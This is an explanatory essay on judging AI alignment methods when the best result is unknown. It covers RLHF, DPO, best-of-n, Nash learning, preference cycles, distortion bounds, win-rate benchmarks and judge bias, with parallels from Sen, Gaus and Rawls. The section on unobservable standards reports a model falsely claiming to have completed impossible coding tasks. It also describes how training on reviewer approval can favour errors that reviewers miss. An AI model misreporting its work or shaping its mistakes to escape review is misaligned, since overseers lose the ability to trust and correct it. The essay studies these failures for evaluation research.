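# Judging alignment methods when the best possible result is unknown

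## Why alignment methods are judged by comparison

An alignment method is a procedure meant to make an AI system behave as people intend, or to help people check whether it does. These systems are mostly large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Researchers who propose an alignment method need evidence that it works, and that evidence is nearly always a comparison. For example, they might show that people preferred the new model's answers to the old model's, or that overseers who used the new procedure caught more errors than those who didn't. Nobody can report how close a model comes to the best possible aligned model, because nobody has that model or knows what it would score.

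### How RLHF turns comparisons into a model

The dominant family of methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses comparisons as its raw material. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard pipeline in three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Developers take a model that has learned only to continue text and train it on examples of requests with good answers.
2. Reward modelling. The fine-tuned model generates several answers to the same request, and people compare them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a numerical score.
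3. Policy optimisation. Developers train the language model (the "policy", in the jargon) to produce answers that score well, often with an algorithm called PPO. A penalty keeps it close to a reference model, the model as it stood before this stage. KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved, sets the size of the penalty.

Companies rarely run this once. They collect new comparisons, refit the reward model and train again.

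People score answers inconsistently, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), and asking them which of two answers is better partly avoids this problem. It also spares them from having to write a perfect answer themselves, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. However, a single choice doesn't show how strongly the person preferred one answer to the other.

To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the probability that a person picks A is

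$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so people should pick A with probability 7.39/10.11, or about 73%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable under this formula. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) labels the idea that people choose this way as an assumption.

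The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A score of 2 therefore means nothing on its own, and the scale has no maximum that would mark a perfect answer.

The early evidence for RLHF was also comparative. The main evidence for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 system trained with this pipeline, was that people preferred its answers to those of much larger models without the training. This is good evidence of an improvement, but it doesn't show how much better a model of the same size could have been.

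### Three reasons why the best result is unknown

#### People do not agree on a standard

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to lose ten kilos in a month. Reply A gives a plan, reply B gives the plan with warnings, and reply C declines and recommends a doctor. One labeller wants information and ranks them A, B, C. Another wants warnings but prefers a refusal to a plan without them, and ranks them B, C, A. A third would rather the chatbot declined but finds the warnings patronising if it does answer, and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so under majority rule there is no best reply. This is known as the Condorcet paradox. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human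 Preferences* (2025) concludes that no reward model can capture the preferences of such a group.

One option is to judge alignment methods by a chosen standard, such as the average benefit across users. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) treat this as a minimal requirement and ask whether users' comparisons contain enough information to meet it. They assume that each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with personal benefits between 0 and 1 multiplied by a number β. A higher β makes choices depend more strongly on benefits.

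A small example based on their model shows the difficulty, with β set at 5 and three equally common kinds of user. Two kinds get a benefit of 0.3 from answer A and nothing from answer B. The third gets nothing from A and 1 from B. Answer B has the higher average benefit, 0.33 against 0.20, yet A wins about 55% of comparisons, because each user's choice counts equally no matter how much the user cares. A reward model fitted to these choices would score A higher.

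Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies only one comparison, every method serves some population badly, even with unlimited users. At β = 5, their bound means that for some population, a method achieves at most roughly 40% of the best achievable average benefit. This is a worst case, and real users may be much easier to satisfy, but a developer couldn't tell from the comparisons alone which situation they were in.

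#### A standard exists, but nobody can observe it

Researchers cannot put a model in charge of a power grid to find out whether it would take harmful actions, even though the question has a factual answer and people could broadly agree on what counts as harmful. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) contrast this with research on making models more capable, where developers train a model, run a benchmark, adjust and repeat. Alignment researchers have to work from proxies such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately flawed models, and probes of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about how the model would behave in real use.

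The difficulty grows when the system knows more than its overseers. Suppose an AI agent writes a long safety analysis of its successor, and expert reviewers approve it. The analysis could still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if developers trained the agent on such approval, its remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Ranking two agents by how often reviewers approve their work could then favour the one whose mistakes are harder to spot.

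There is some evidence that models produce misleading reports of this sort. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's own finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. The testers could count the false reports because they knew the tasks were impossible, but someone reviewing an ordinary task that was too hard to check would have had only the model's report to rely on.

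#### The standard is clear, but nobody can compute the best solution

Even if we removed both difficulties by fixing one reward model and assuming that its score minus the KL penalty is exactly what everyone wants, the best policy would still be hard to build. We can write down a formula for it, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about $10^{470}$ possible replies of a hundred pieces each, too many for any computer to score.

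Developers therefore search for a better model by training in small steps, and they stop when progress stalls or the money runs out. This is related to local search in computer science, which Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez describe in *When Is Local Search Both Effective and Efficient?* as moving from one candidate solution to an adjacent one until no neighbour is better. Developers have no proof that the model they stop at is the best possible. A different learning rate might have produced a better one, and the only practical way to find out is to train with it and compare the results.

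An ordinary RLHF project usually has all of these problems at once. Its labellers disagree with each other and miss errors, and its training run falls short of even the best result possible under its own reward model.

### Can one rank options without knowing the best?

Political philosophers have argued for years about a similar problem, with just societies in place of aligned models. John Rawls and many after him began by working out what a perfectly just society would look like. In *The Idea of Justice*, a lecture that previewed his book of that name, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2008) objected that we can compare societies without knowing this. He argued that nobody has to identify the perfect picture to argue for a Picasso over a Dali, and that knowing Everest is the tallest mountain does not help anyone decide whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley.

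Sen also argued that knowing what a perfect society looks like would not be enough to rank imperfect ones. Societies fall short in different respects, and a description of the perfect one does not include the weights needed to add up the shortfalls. The same problem arises with AI models. If one model refuses too many harmless requests and another flatters its users, a full description of the ideal model, which does neither, would not be enough to determine which is closer to it. And if the ideal is used to sort models into "aligned" and "not aligned", every current model presumably falls into the same category.

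Sen cautioned that a series of comparisons is sure to identify a best option only if the ranking is complete and transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) and the set of options is finite. The example of the three labellers above does not meet these conditions. Sen accepted partial rankings, which can settle many practical questions while leaving others open.

*Sen on Justice and Rights*, Kamm's review of Sen's book, separates his claim that people can judge without an ideal from his claim that they should act without pursuing one. The first claim seems hard to deny. Gerald Gaus's argument in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) challenges the second.

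Gaus (2018) restated that argument with a small example. A society runs each of four areas of life, such as public goods and income distribution, through markets, bureaucracy or democratic vote. It scores 50 on a scale of justice, and the ideal arrangement scores 100. Changing one area to match the ideal brings the society structurally closer to it but lowers justice to 40, because the areas interact. For example, if public goods are put to a vote while incomes are left to the market, the rich may capture the vote. A different change raises justice to 60 but moves the society's structure away from the ideal. Anyone who always picks the better available option will choose 60 and may never reach 100. Gaus called this dilemma "The Choice" and argued that it becomes almost certain to arise as the number of interacting parts grows.

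Gaus did not recommend marching toward the ideal, because he thought people know little beyond their own neighbourhood and their picture of the ideal will change as they approach it. *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, takes his advice to be that one should probably climb whatever mountain one is already on, and notes that this is close to Sen's view. Gaus and Sen therefore disagree less than it first appears. Both would have people compare nearby options, though Gaus also warns about what they can lose by doing so.

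How much agents lose by not knowing where the highest peak is depends on the terrain. In *Pursuing social progress*, Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026) tried to measure this loss with a simulation. They generated thousands of artificial landscapes on a 33-by-33 grid, each with between one and nineteen peaks, and released two main kinds of agent. Climbers moved to the best neighbouring square and stopped when no neighbour was better. Ideal-seekers knew where the highest peak was and moved to the best of the three neighbouring squares closest to it.

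The ideal-seekers always reached the highest peak, though about 17% of their steps led downhill. The climbers reached it only 35% of the time and ended, on average, at about 73% of its value. With some squares removed to represent arrangements that cannot exist in practice, ideal-seekers reached the peak 67% of the time and climbers 31%. But the ideal-seekers that failed ended lower, at around 37% of the peak's value, compared with 56% for the climbers that failed.

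These figures describe an invented terrain, and Hankins and colleagues say that the version without obstacles is extremely generous to the ideal-seekers. The more useful lesson for alignment is probably qualitative. Ideal-seekers need to know where the ideal is, and alignment researchers don't, so they have to be climbers. If the parts of a training recipe interact as Gaus's institutions do, a lab can make a long series of real improvements and still stop on a lesser peak, where every neighbouring option looks worse, just as it would on the highest peak.

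### What a good procedure can make up for

When the best possible result is unknown, a sound procedure for comparing methods may be enough, depending on why the result is unknown. Rawls's work is useful on this question, despite Sen's criticism of it. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) classifies procedures by whether there is an independent standard for the right outcome and whether some feasible procedure is sure to reach it.

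Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for a fair result and a procedure sure to meet it. To divide a cake equally, for example, a group can have one person cut it and take the last piece. Imperfect procedural justice has the standard but no sure procedure. A criminal trial should convict the defendant only if he committed the crime, but even a carefully run trial sometimes reaches the wrong verdict. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. Any distribution of money that results from a series of fair bets is fair because the bets were fair.

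Disagreement about the standard comes closest to the pure case. If no reply to the dieter is best in itself, then perhaps the right reply is whichever one a fair vote selects. Such a vote supports only the claim that the model is best by the standard this procedure sets. Rawls also required that the procedure actually be carried out. It is not enough that a fair procedure could have led to the outcome, so a reward model that predicts how people would have voted gives weaker support than a vote. Anyone who adopts average benefit as the standard, as Gölz and colleagues do, is no longer dealing with the pure case, because that standard is independent of the procedure. Rawls made the same observation about utilitarians, who regard institutions as imperfect means of meeting an independent standard.

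Judging alignment methods against a hidden standard is like a criminal trial, where a fair procedure can still reach the wrong verdict. There is a fact about what the model would do, but even a fair, careful comparison with honest judges can rank the wrong method first.

The problem of computation also counts as imperfect on Rawls's definition, since no feasible search is guaranteed to find the optimum. It is a milder case, though, because anyone can apply the standard correctly to the candidates in hand, just as anyone can weigh two slices of cake. If we stipulate that the reward model is the standard, we can take enough samples to tell which of two trained models scores higher, but we still don't know how much higher a third model might have scored.

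### Order and distance

A comparison can show that model A beats model B without showing how far A is from the best possible model. If judges pick A's answers over B's 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula places A one unit above B, but the best possible model could be half a unit or fifty units above A.

A developer choosing between A and B only needs to know which is better. Deciding whether A is safe to release, or whether further work is worth the money, takes more than a ranking. Suppose B scores 65 on a test and A scores 70. A has closed half of the gap between B and the best achievable score if that score is 75, but only a seventh if it is 100. Some experiments report this share directly, notably those on weak-to-strong training, where a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The share they report depends on the estimate of the best achievable score.

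Even a ranking of methods holds only among those that somebody has tried. Gaus pointed out that any theory built on "better than" can call an option best only in the sense that it beats the others in some set, so adding a stronger option changes which one is best.

If a paper reports that method A beats method B with a win rate of 60% (the share of comparisons in which A's output was preferred), that result depends on several choices that are not visible in the figure. One is the objective, which can mean what each method optimises or what the researchers want to draw conclusions about, and the two can differ a good deal. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two medical services that run the same model. One passes questions straight to the model, while the other first makes it ask about the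 patient's history, medications and allergies. The services behave differently with patients, but a test of the model alone would give them the same score.

A comparison depends on the judge, the person or model that decides which output is better, who may miss errors or favour a certain style. It also depends on the baseline, the method or model that the new one is reported to beat, because almost any new method looks good against a weak baseline. Uneven tuning can have the same effect. If researchers tried fifty settings for their own method and one for its rival, their method may have won because of the extra tuning. Many papers also leave out the ceiling, an estimate of the best score anyone could reach. Without it, readers can tell which method scored higher but not how close either is to the best possible result.

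## What "optimal" means inside RLHF and preference learning

In RLHF, once developers have chosen a reward model, a reference model and the weight of the KL penalty, exactly one policy is best by that standard, and a short formula describes it. Developers can't build the policy directly from the formula, but it shows what training aims at and how much "optimal" depends on choices they made before training.

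### The best policy under a fixed reward

A policy π gives each reply y to a prompt x some probability π(y|x). RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's replies. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over those same replies. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model, and it grows as the policy moves probability onto replies that the reference model rarely gives. The number β is the price of each unit of KL. (It is unrelated to the β in the model of Gölz and colleagues, which measures how strongly users' choices depend on their benefits. That quantity appears below as s.)

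To find the best policy, put both terms into a single average:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y|x)}\right]$$

The values in the numerator do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), gives a proper policy:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Substituting this back gives an identity that *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) also uses:

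$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. KL is never negative, and it is zero only when two distributions are identical, so π* is the only optimal policy. Every other policy scores lower than π* by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*.

Suppose someone asks whether they can take two medicines together, and the model has three possible replies. With β = 1, the calculation looks like this:

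| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × e^reward | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: vague | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B: useful and careful | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C: detailed and confident | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The best policy still gives A and B almost half the time, even though C has the highest reward. Always giving C would earn a reward of 2 minus a KL penalty of 1.61, for a total of 0.39. The untrained reference model scores 0.70, and the best policy scores 1.03. If developers halve β to 0.5, the best policy gives C 80% of the time. People's comparisons do not determine β, so developers have to choose it on other grounds.

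Now suppose that reply C recommends a dangerous combination. Its true value is −2, but labellers liked its confident tone and the reward model learned to give it a reward of 2. The policy in the last column, π*, is still the exact optimum of J, but it gives C, the worst answer, 53% of the time, more often than any other. Training has lowered the average true value from −0.10 to −0.77. With the correct reward, the best policy would have given C only 2% of the time and averaged 0.57. Better optimisation cannot fix this, because it only brings the policy closer to π*.

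"This policy is optimal" therefore means that the policy is best by the standard a given procedure sets. Here the procedure consists of the reward model, the reference model, the choice of KL as the measure of change, and β.

A reward model can look accurate on typical output even when the policy that is optimal under it usually gives bad replies. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which the reference model usually gives a good reply and rarely a bad one. Suppose that bad replies make up 1% of its output, and that an automated judge scores them 1 when their true value is −1. A check on typical output would find very little wrong, because the judge is right about the other 99%. But at β = 0.2 the optimal policy gives bad replies 60% of the time, and at β = 0.1 it gives almost nothing else. Dandapanthula and colleagues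 propose collecting expert labels on the replies that an optimised model might give, instead of on typical ones. They can then bound how much worse the resulting policy is than the one the true reward would have produced, but only by assuming that the judge's scores are close to the truth. They admit that developers typically cannot verify this assumption.

### Best-of-n as a reference point

Best-of-n sampling needs no further training of the language model. The developer draws n replies from the same reference model, scores them with the same reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. In the idealised case, the method's win rate against the reference model and its KL divergence from that model are easy to calculate, so it is useful for judging other methods.

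Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n+1) against a single fresh reply from the reference model, if there are no ties and the judge uses the same reward that best-of-n uses to choose its output. The n candidates and the fresh reply all come from the reference model, so each of the n + 1 replies is equally likely to score highest. Best-of-n wins whenever the highest-scoring reply is one of its n candidates.

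For the KL divergence, replace each reply by its percentile q among the reference model's replies, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under the reference model, q is spread evenly. The highest of n draws has density nqⁿ⁻¹, so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nq^{n-1}\ln\left(nq^{n-1}\right)dq=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With n = 4, best-of-n wins 80% of comparisons at a KL cost of 1.386 − 0.75, or about 0.64.

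Researchers often treated the KL formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. They gave the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At n = 4, the true KL is about 0.46, and the win rate is 72% if ties count as half a win. As n grows, the formula rises without limit, but the true KL never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. The formula is fairly accurate when the model almost never gives the same reply twice, and less accurate when replies often repeat, as with "What is the capital of France?" Published curves based on the formula may therefore have made best-of-n look worse than it was, but never better.

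*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the highest win rate possible at a given KL from the reference model. A reply's percentile q is its chance of beating a random reply from the reference model. Maximising the win rate is therefore the RLHF problem with q in place of the reward, and the best policy is proportional to π_ref times e^(cq), where the constant c depends on how much KL is allowed. At a KL of 0.64, the same as best-of-4, this policy wins about 80.4% of comparisons, while best-of-4 wins 80%. The gap between the optimal policy and best-of-n is largest at n = 2, where it is under one percentage point. These figures assume that ties are negligible. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that rewards such as the share of tests a program passes produce many ties, and the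 formula is then only an approximation.

This is a rare case in which researchers know the best possible result. If a trained policy has a KL of 0.64 and wins 70% of comparisons judged by the same reward, its win rate is about ten percentage points below the best achievable at that KL. Researchers can determine this without training a better policy.

The result depends on measuring success by win rate. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so in the medicine example best-of-4 returns reply C 59% of the time whether its score is 2 or 200. The RLHF optimum would return C almost every time at a score of 200. If the goal is high average reward, best-of-n can do noticeably worse than the optimum. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which best-of-n stays well short of the best trade-off between reward and KL until n reaches about 50.

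*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) showed that the two policies become equivalent as replies get longer, under strong assumptions, including that the model picks each word-piece independently of the others. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extended the result to models in which each piece depends on recent ones. In both cases n has to grow exponentially with the length of the reply, so the theorems may have little bearing on a developer who draws 16 samples.

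Theorists have reached opposite but compatible verdicts on best-of-n because they define success differently. Huang and colleagues had proved that it is suboptimal when success means a high average true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved that it is optimal for win rate if n is well chosen and the reward model orders typical pairs of replies nearly correctly. They favour win rate partly because they question whether a true numerical reward exists when people have only ever supplied comparisons. Win rate seems reasonable for ordinary chat, but it is less convincing where some failures are far worse than others, because it counts a slightly clumsy reply and a lethal one as one loss each.

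None of these results helps if the reward is wrong. When C is actually the worst reply, best-of-4 beats the reference model in 77% of comparisons scored by the flawed reward model but in 38% scored by the true values, counting ties as half a win.

Low KL does not guarantee unchanged behaviour either. Gui and colleagues trained models with several methods and compared those with similar win rates. Some of the DPO models gave replies nearly twice as long as before, and the estimated KL did not reflect such differences well. Two policies at the same KL from the reference model can behave very differently, so the best method at a given KL may not be the one that changes behaviour least in ways people notice.

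### When DPO has the same optimum as RLHF

DPO, short for direct preference optimisation, does without a separate reward model. Its inventors rearranged the formula for the best policy to give the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so this term cancels. In the medicine example, the logarithms for A, B and C are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2 shifted down by 1.03. Developers can therefore recover the reward differences from the policy, and they can fit the policy directly to people's choices. For each pair, with $y_w$ the reply that the person preferred and $y_l$ the other, DPO minimises

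$$-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right),\qquad\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This leads to the RLHF optimum only under certain conditions. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) sets them out for an idealised family of policies. People's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a single reward function. The model must be able to represent π* (realisability). There must be enough comparisons, and they must cover the replies that matter under π*.

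Kim and colleagues also showed that if developers collect all their comparisons from the reference model in advance, cutting the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many comparisons in the worst case. If developers instead draw new pairs from the current policy after every round, and each round is large enough, the same reduction takes only a fixed number of extra rounds. Two versions of DPO with the same optimum can therefore differ greatly in how close they get to it.

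*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves that any policy obtained by fitting a reward model and optimising it perfectly also minimises the DPO loss, but that the DPO loss can have other minimisers when the comparisons leave some replies out. Its counterexample has three replies. The reference model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third, and the data consist of one comparison, in which the first reply beat the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second reply has probability zero and the first does not. A policy that gives the first reply 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss, although the third reply was never compared with anything. The RLHF optimum never gives the third reply, because it multiplies each reply's probability under the reference model by a finite number,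 and the third reply's probability there is zero.

The proof depends heavily on the reference model giving the third reply zero probability, but real language models give nearly every reply some tiny probability. If the reference model sometimes gave the third reply, the single comparison would leave that reply's reward undetermined. A reward model could then score the third reply very highly and still fit the data equally well, and RLHF could end up with much the same policy as DPO. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence against DPO than it first appears.

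In practice, though, PPO samples new replies during training and applies the KL penalty to them, whereas standard DPO trains only on the replies in its dataset. In a small test with eight prompts and eight possible replies, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one reply outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probability of such replies low. Researchers have to test which method does better on real tasks, and the answer has changed more than once.

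### When people's preferences form a cycle

All of this assumes that a single reward function can describe what people want. The cycle among the three labellers in the dieting example is a simple counterexample. If equally large groups of people share each labeller's views, each reply wins as often as it loses. The fitted reward model then gives all three replies the same score, so the best RLHF policy is the unchanged reference model. A developer might conclude that people didn't care which reply they got, even though everyone had a clear favourite.

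Suppose instead that the groups differ in size, with 40% of people ranking the replies A, B, C, 35% ranking them B, C, A, and 25% ranking them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. If developers show every pair equally often, the fitted scores order the replies by their overall share of wins, which is 52.5% for A, 55% for B and 42.5% for C. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. Reply B gets the highest reward, and with a weak KL penalty the policy will nearly always give it, although 65% of people prefer A.

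*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says such scores have a "decisive disadvantage" because they cannot represent cycles. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) instead drops the scores and treats the problem as a game. Two policies each produce a reply, and people's preferences decide the winner. The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average.

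In the example, the equilibrium policy gives A 50% of the time, C 30% and B, the favourite under RLHF, only 20%. A rival that always gave A would tie with A, win 65% of its comparisons against B and win 40% against C. Weighted by how often the policy gives each reply, the rival's win rate would be exactly 50%. The same is true of always giving B or always giving C.

The same paper proved that the equilibrium exists and is unique once a KL term is added to the game, but finding it in practice can be harder. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identified a possible instability when a model simply trains against itself, and added a stabilising step. People may also dislike getting a different answer at random each time they ask. "No rival beats it" is another procedure-relative standard. It accounts for how many people prefer each reply, but not how much they care.

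### Bounding the loss against an unknown optimum

Gölz and colleagues found a way to connect such comparisons with average benefit. They define the distortion of a method as

$$\text{distortion}=\max_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\text{best achievable average benefit}}{\text{average benefit under the method's policy}}$$

with as many comparisons as the method could want. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that for some population the method achieves only half of what was possible. Where there is a limit on KL, the best achievable benefit is also subject to that limit.

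Nobody needs to know the best policy to bound this ratio. The proof for Nash learning takes only a few steps. A user who gets benefit u from one reply and v from another picks the first with probability σ(s(u − v)). This is a curve, but as long as benefits lie between 0 and 1, it stays below a simple linear expression:

$$\sigma(s(u-v))-\tfrac12\ \le\ s\,(Lu-\ell v),\qquad L=\tfrac14,\quad \ell=\frac{\sigma(s)-\frac12}{s}$$

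No policy beats the Nash policy on average, so the Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best policy, whatever that is. The average of the left-hand side over these comparisons is therefore zero or more, so the average of the right-hand side must be too. This means that L times the Nash policy's average benefit is at least ℓ times the best policy's, so the distortion is at most L/ℓ.

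At s = 5, a user who gets the full benefit from one reply and none from the other picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The bounds are then as follows:

| Method | No limit on KL | With a limit on KL |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least 2.53 | at least 2.53 |
| Nash learning | 2.53 | at most 2.53 |
| RLHF, and DPO in this model | above 2.53, at most 6.42 | can grow exponentially with s |

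The first row expresses the 40% limit mentioned earlier as a ratio. Nash learning matches that limit, so no method can offer a better worst-case guarantee from one comparison per user.

The bound improves when users choose less reliably. At s = 1, they pick the better of two such replies only 73% of the time, and the distortion of Nash learning falls to 1.08. If people sometimes choose the reply they like less, and do so more often when they barely care, the share of choices a reply wins carries some information about how strongly they feel, which is lost if everyone always picks their favourite.

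The poor result for RLHF under a KL limit comes from a mismatch between the comparisons and the reference model. In Gölz and colleagues' example, nearly all the data compare either reply A or reply B with a popular third reply, C, which the reference model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but gets the order of A and B wrong. Because the KL limit rules out C, the policy can give only A or B, and it gives the one that only a tiny minority likes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the compared replies come from the reference model itself, as they often do in the first round of a real project.

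If a developer uses Nash learning and the assumptions hold with s = 5, users get at least 39% of the best average benefit available within the same KL limit. This doesn't show that Nash learning was better than RLHF for these particular users, because both bounds describe worst cases.

In the example of the unequal groups, suppose everyone gets a benefit of 1 from their first choice, 0.5 from their second and nothing from their third. RLHF, which nearly always gives B, achieves an average benefit of 0.55, and the Nash policy achieves 0.50. But if the two smaller groups care less about the outcome and get only a tenth of those benefits, RLHF achieves 0.24 and the Nash policy 0.27. People who always choose the reply they prefer would make the same choices in both cases, so the comparisons alone can't show which method served them better.

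The assumptions are also demanding. Benefits must be comparable between people and lie on a common scale from 0 to 1, and everyone must choose with the same s. The analysis treats one prompt at a time and assumes that the policy can represent any distribution of replies. The size of the guarantee depends on s, so a developer needs to know s to calculate it.

The "best achievable" policy in the definition is the best only among policies that give every user the same distribution of replies. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that a policy with information about its users can do better. If half of users want only reply A and the other half want only reply B, no single distribution achieves an average benefit above 0.5, but a policy that can tell the two groups apart can achieve 1.

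Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that learns one policy for many overlapping groups, and tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and used held-back ratings to measure the actual benefit. They measured distortion against the best fixed distribution for each group, which they could calculate only because they had everyone's ratings. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning.

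## How the choice of judge and anchor model shapes a ranking

The win rate of best-of-n was easy to calculate because the judge used the same reward as the method. In most published comparisons, the judge is a person or another language model, and the result also depends on which anchor model the researchers chose.

### How a win-rate benchmark works

AlpacaEval is a typical win-rate benchmark, and many papers on preference training report scores on it. As Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues describe it in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), it works like this:

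1. The model under test answers a fixed list of 805 prompts.
2. An anchor model, which is the same for every model tested, answers them too. In the 2024 version this was GPT-4 Turbo.
3. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, sees each prompt with both answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better.
4. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate, and a public table ranks models by it.

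The anchor scores 50% against itself. A model that scores 60% against the anchor ranks above one that scores 55%, even though the judge never compared the two directly. The ranking relies on the assumption that results against the anchor predict how two models would do against each other.

Benchmarks use an anchor because it reduces the number of judgements needed. Ranking 22 models on 750 prompts takes about 16,000 judgements with an anchor, but 173,250 if every model is compared with every other.

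Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) has human judges and no anchor. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes. Researchers often check automatic benchmarks against its ranking, though Dubois and colleagues call it only a "silver standard" because voters may also reward superficial features.

### What random errors by the judge do

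Suppose system A gives the better answer on a share w of the prompts, and the judge picks the better answer with probability q. A wins a comparison when it is better and the judge is right, or when it is worse and the judge is wrong:

$$\text{observed win rate}=qw+(1-q)(1-w)=(1-q)+(2q-1)w$$

Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time, about as accurate as the one Google researchers used to compare RLHF algorithms. If method A's true win rate is 60%, its observed win rate is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 54%.

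With 200 independent prompts, the standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval is 47% to 61%, so the researchers can't rule out that the two systems are equally good. With a perfect judge, the interval would have been 53% to 67%. To have an 80% chance of detecting A's advantage in a one-sided test at the 5% level, they would need about 150 prompts with a perfect judge and about 960 with this one.

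Researchers who know q can solve the formula for w and recover the 60%. This correction removes the shrinkage, but it also divides by 2q − 1, which is 0.4 here, so the interval widens to between 43% and 77%. Estimating q requires a set of reliably labelled answers.

Many safety tests are too small to measure success rates precisely. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that common safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%, and that doesn't account for the judge's mistakes.

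The formula also assumes that the judge's errors are independent of which system gave the better answer. Such errors shrink the measured gap between two systems but can't reverse it as long as q is above one half, whereas errors that favour one system can. Suppose A writes long answers and the judge likes length, so the judge is right 85% of the time when A is better but only 60% of the time when B is. If A is really better on just 40% of prompts, it wins 0.85 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 58%. The worse system comes first even though the judge is right on 70% of prompts, and adding prompts would only make the wrong result look more certain.

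### Length, style and a model that ignored the question

AlpacaEval began as a development tool for a single model, Alpaca. Its makers randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because they had found that people had biases similar to the judge's. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers had a reason to exploit the judge's biases.

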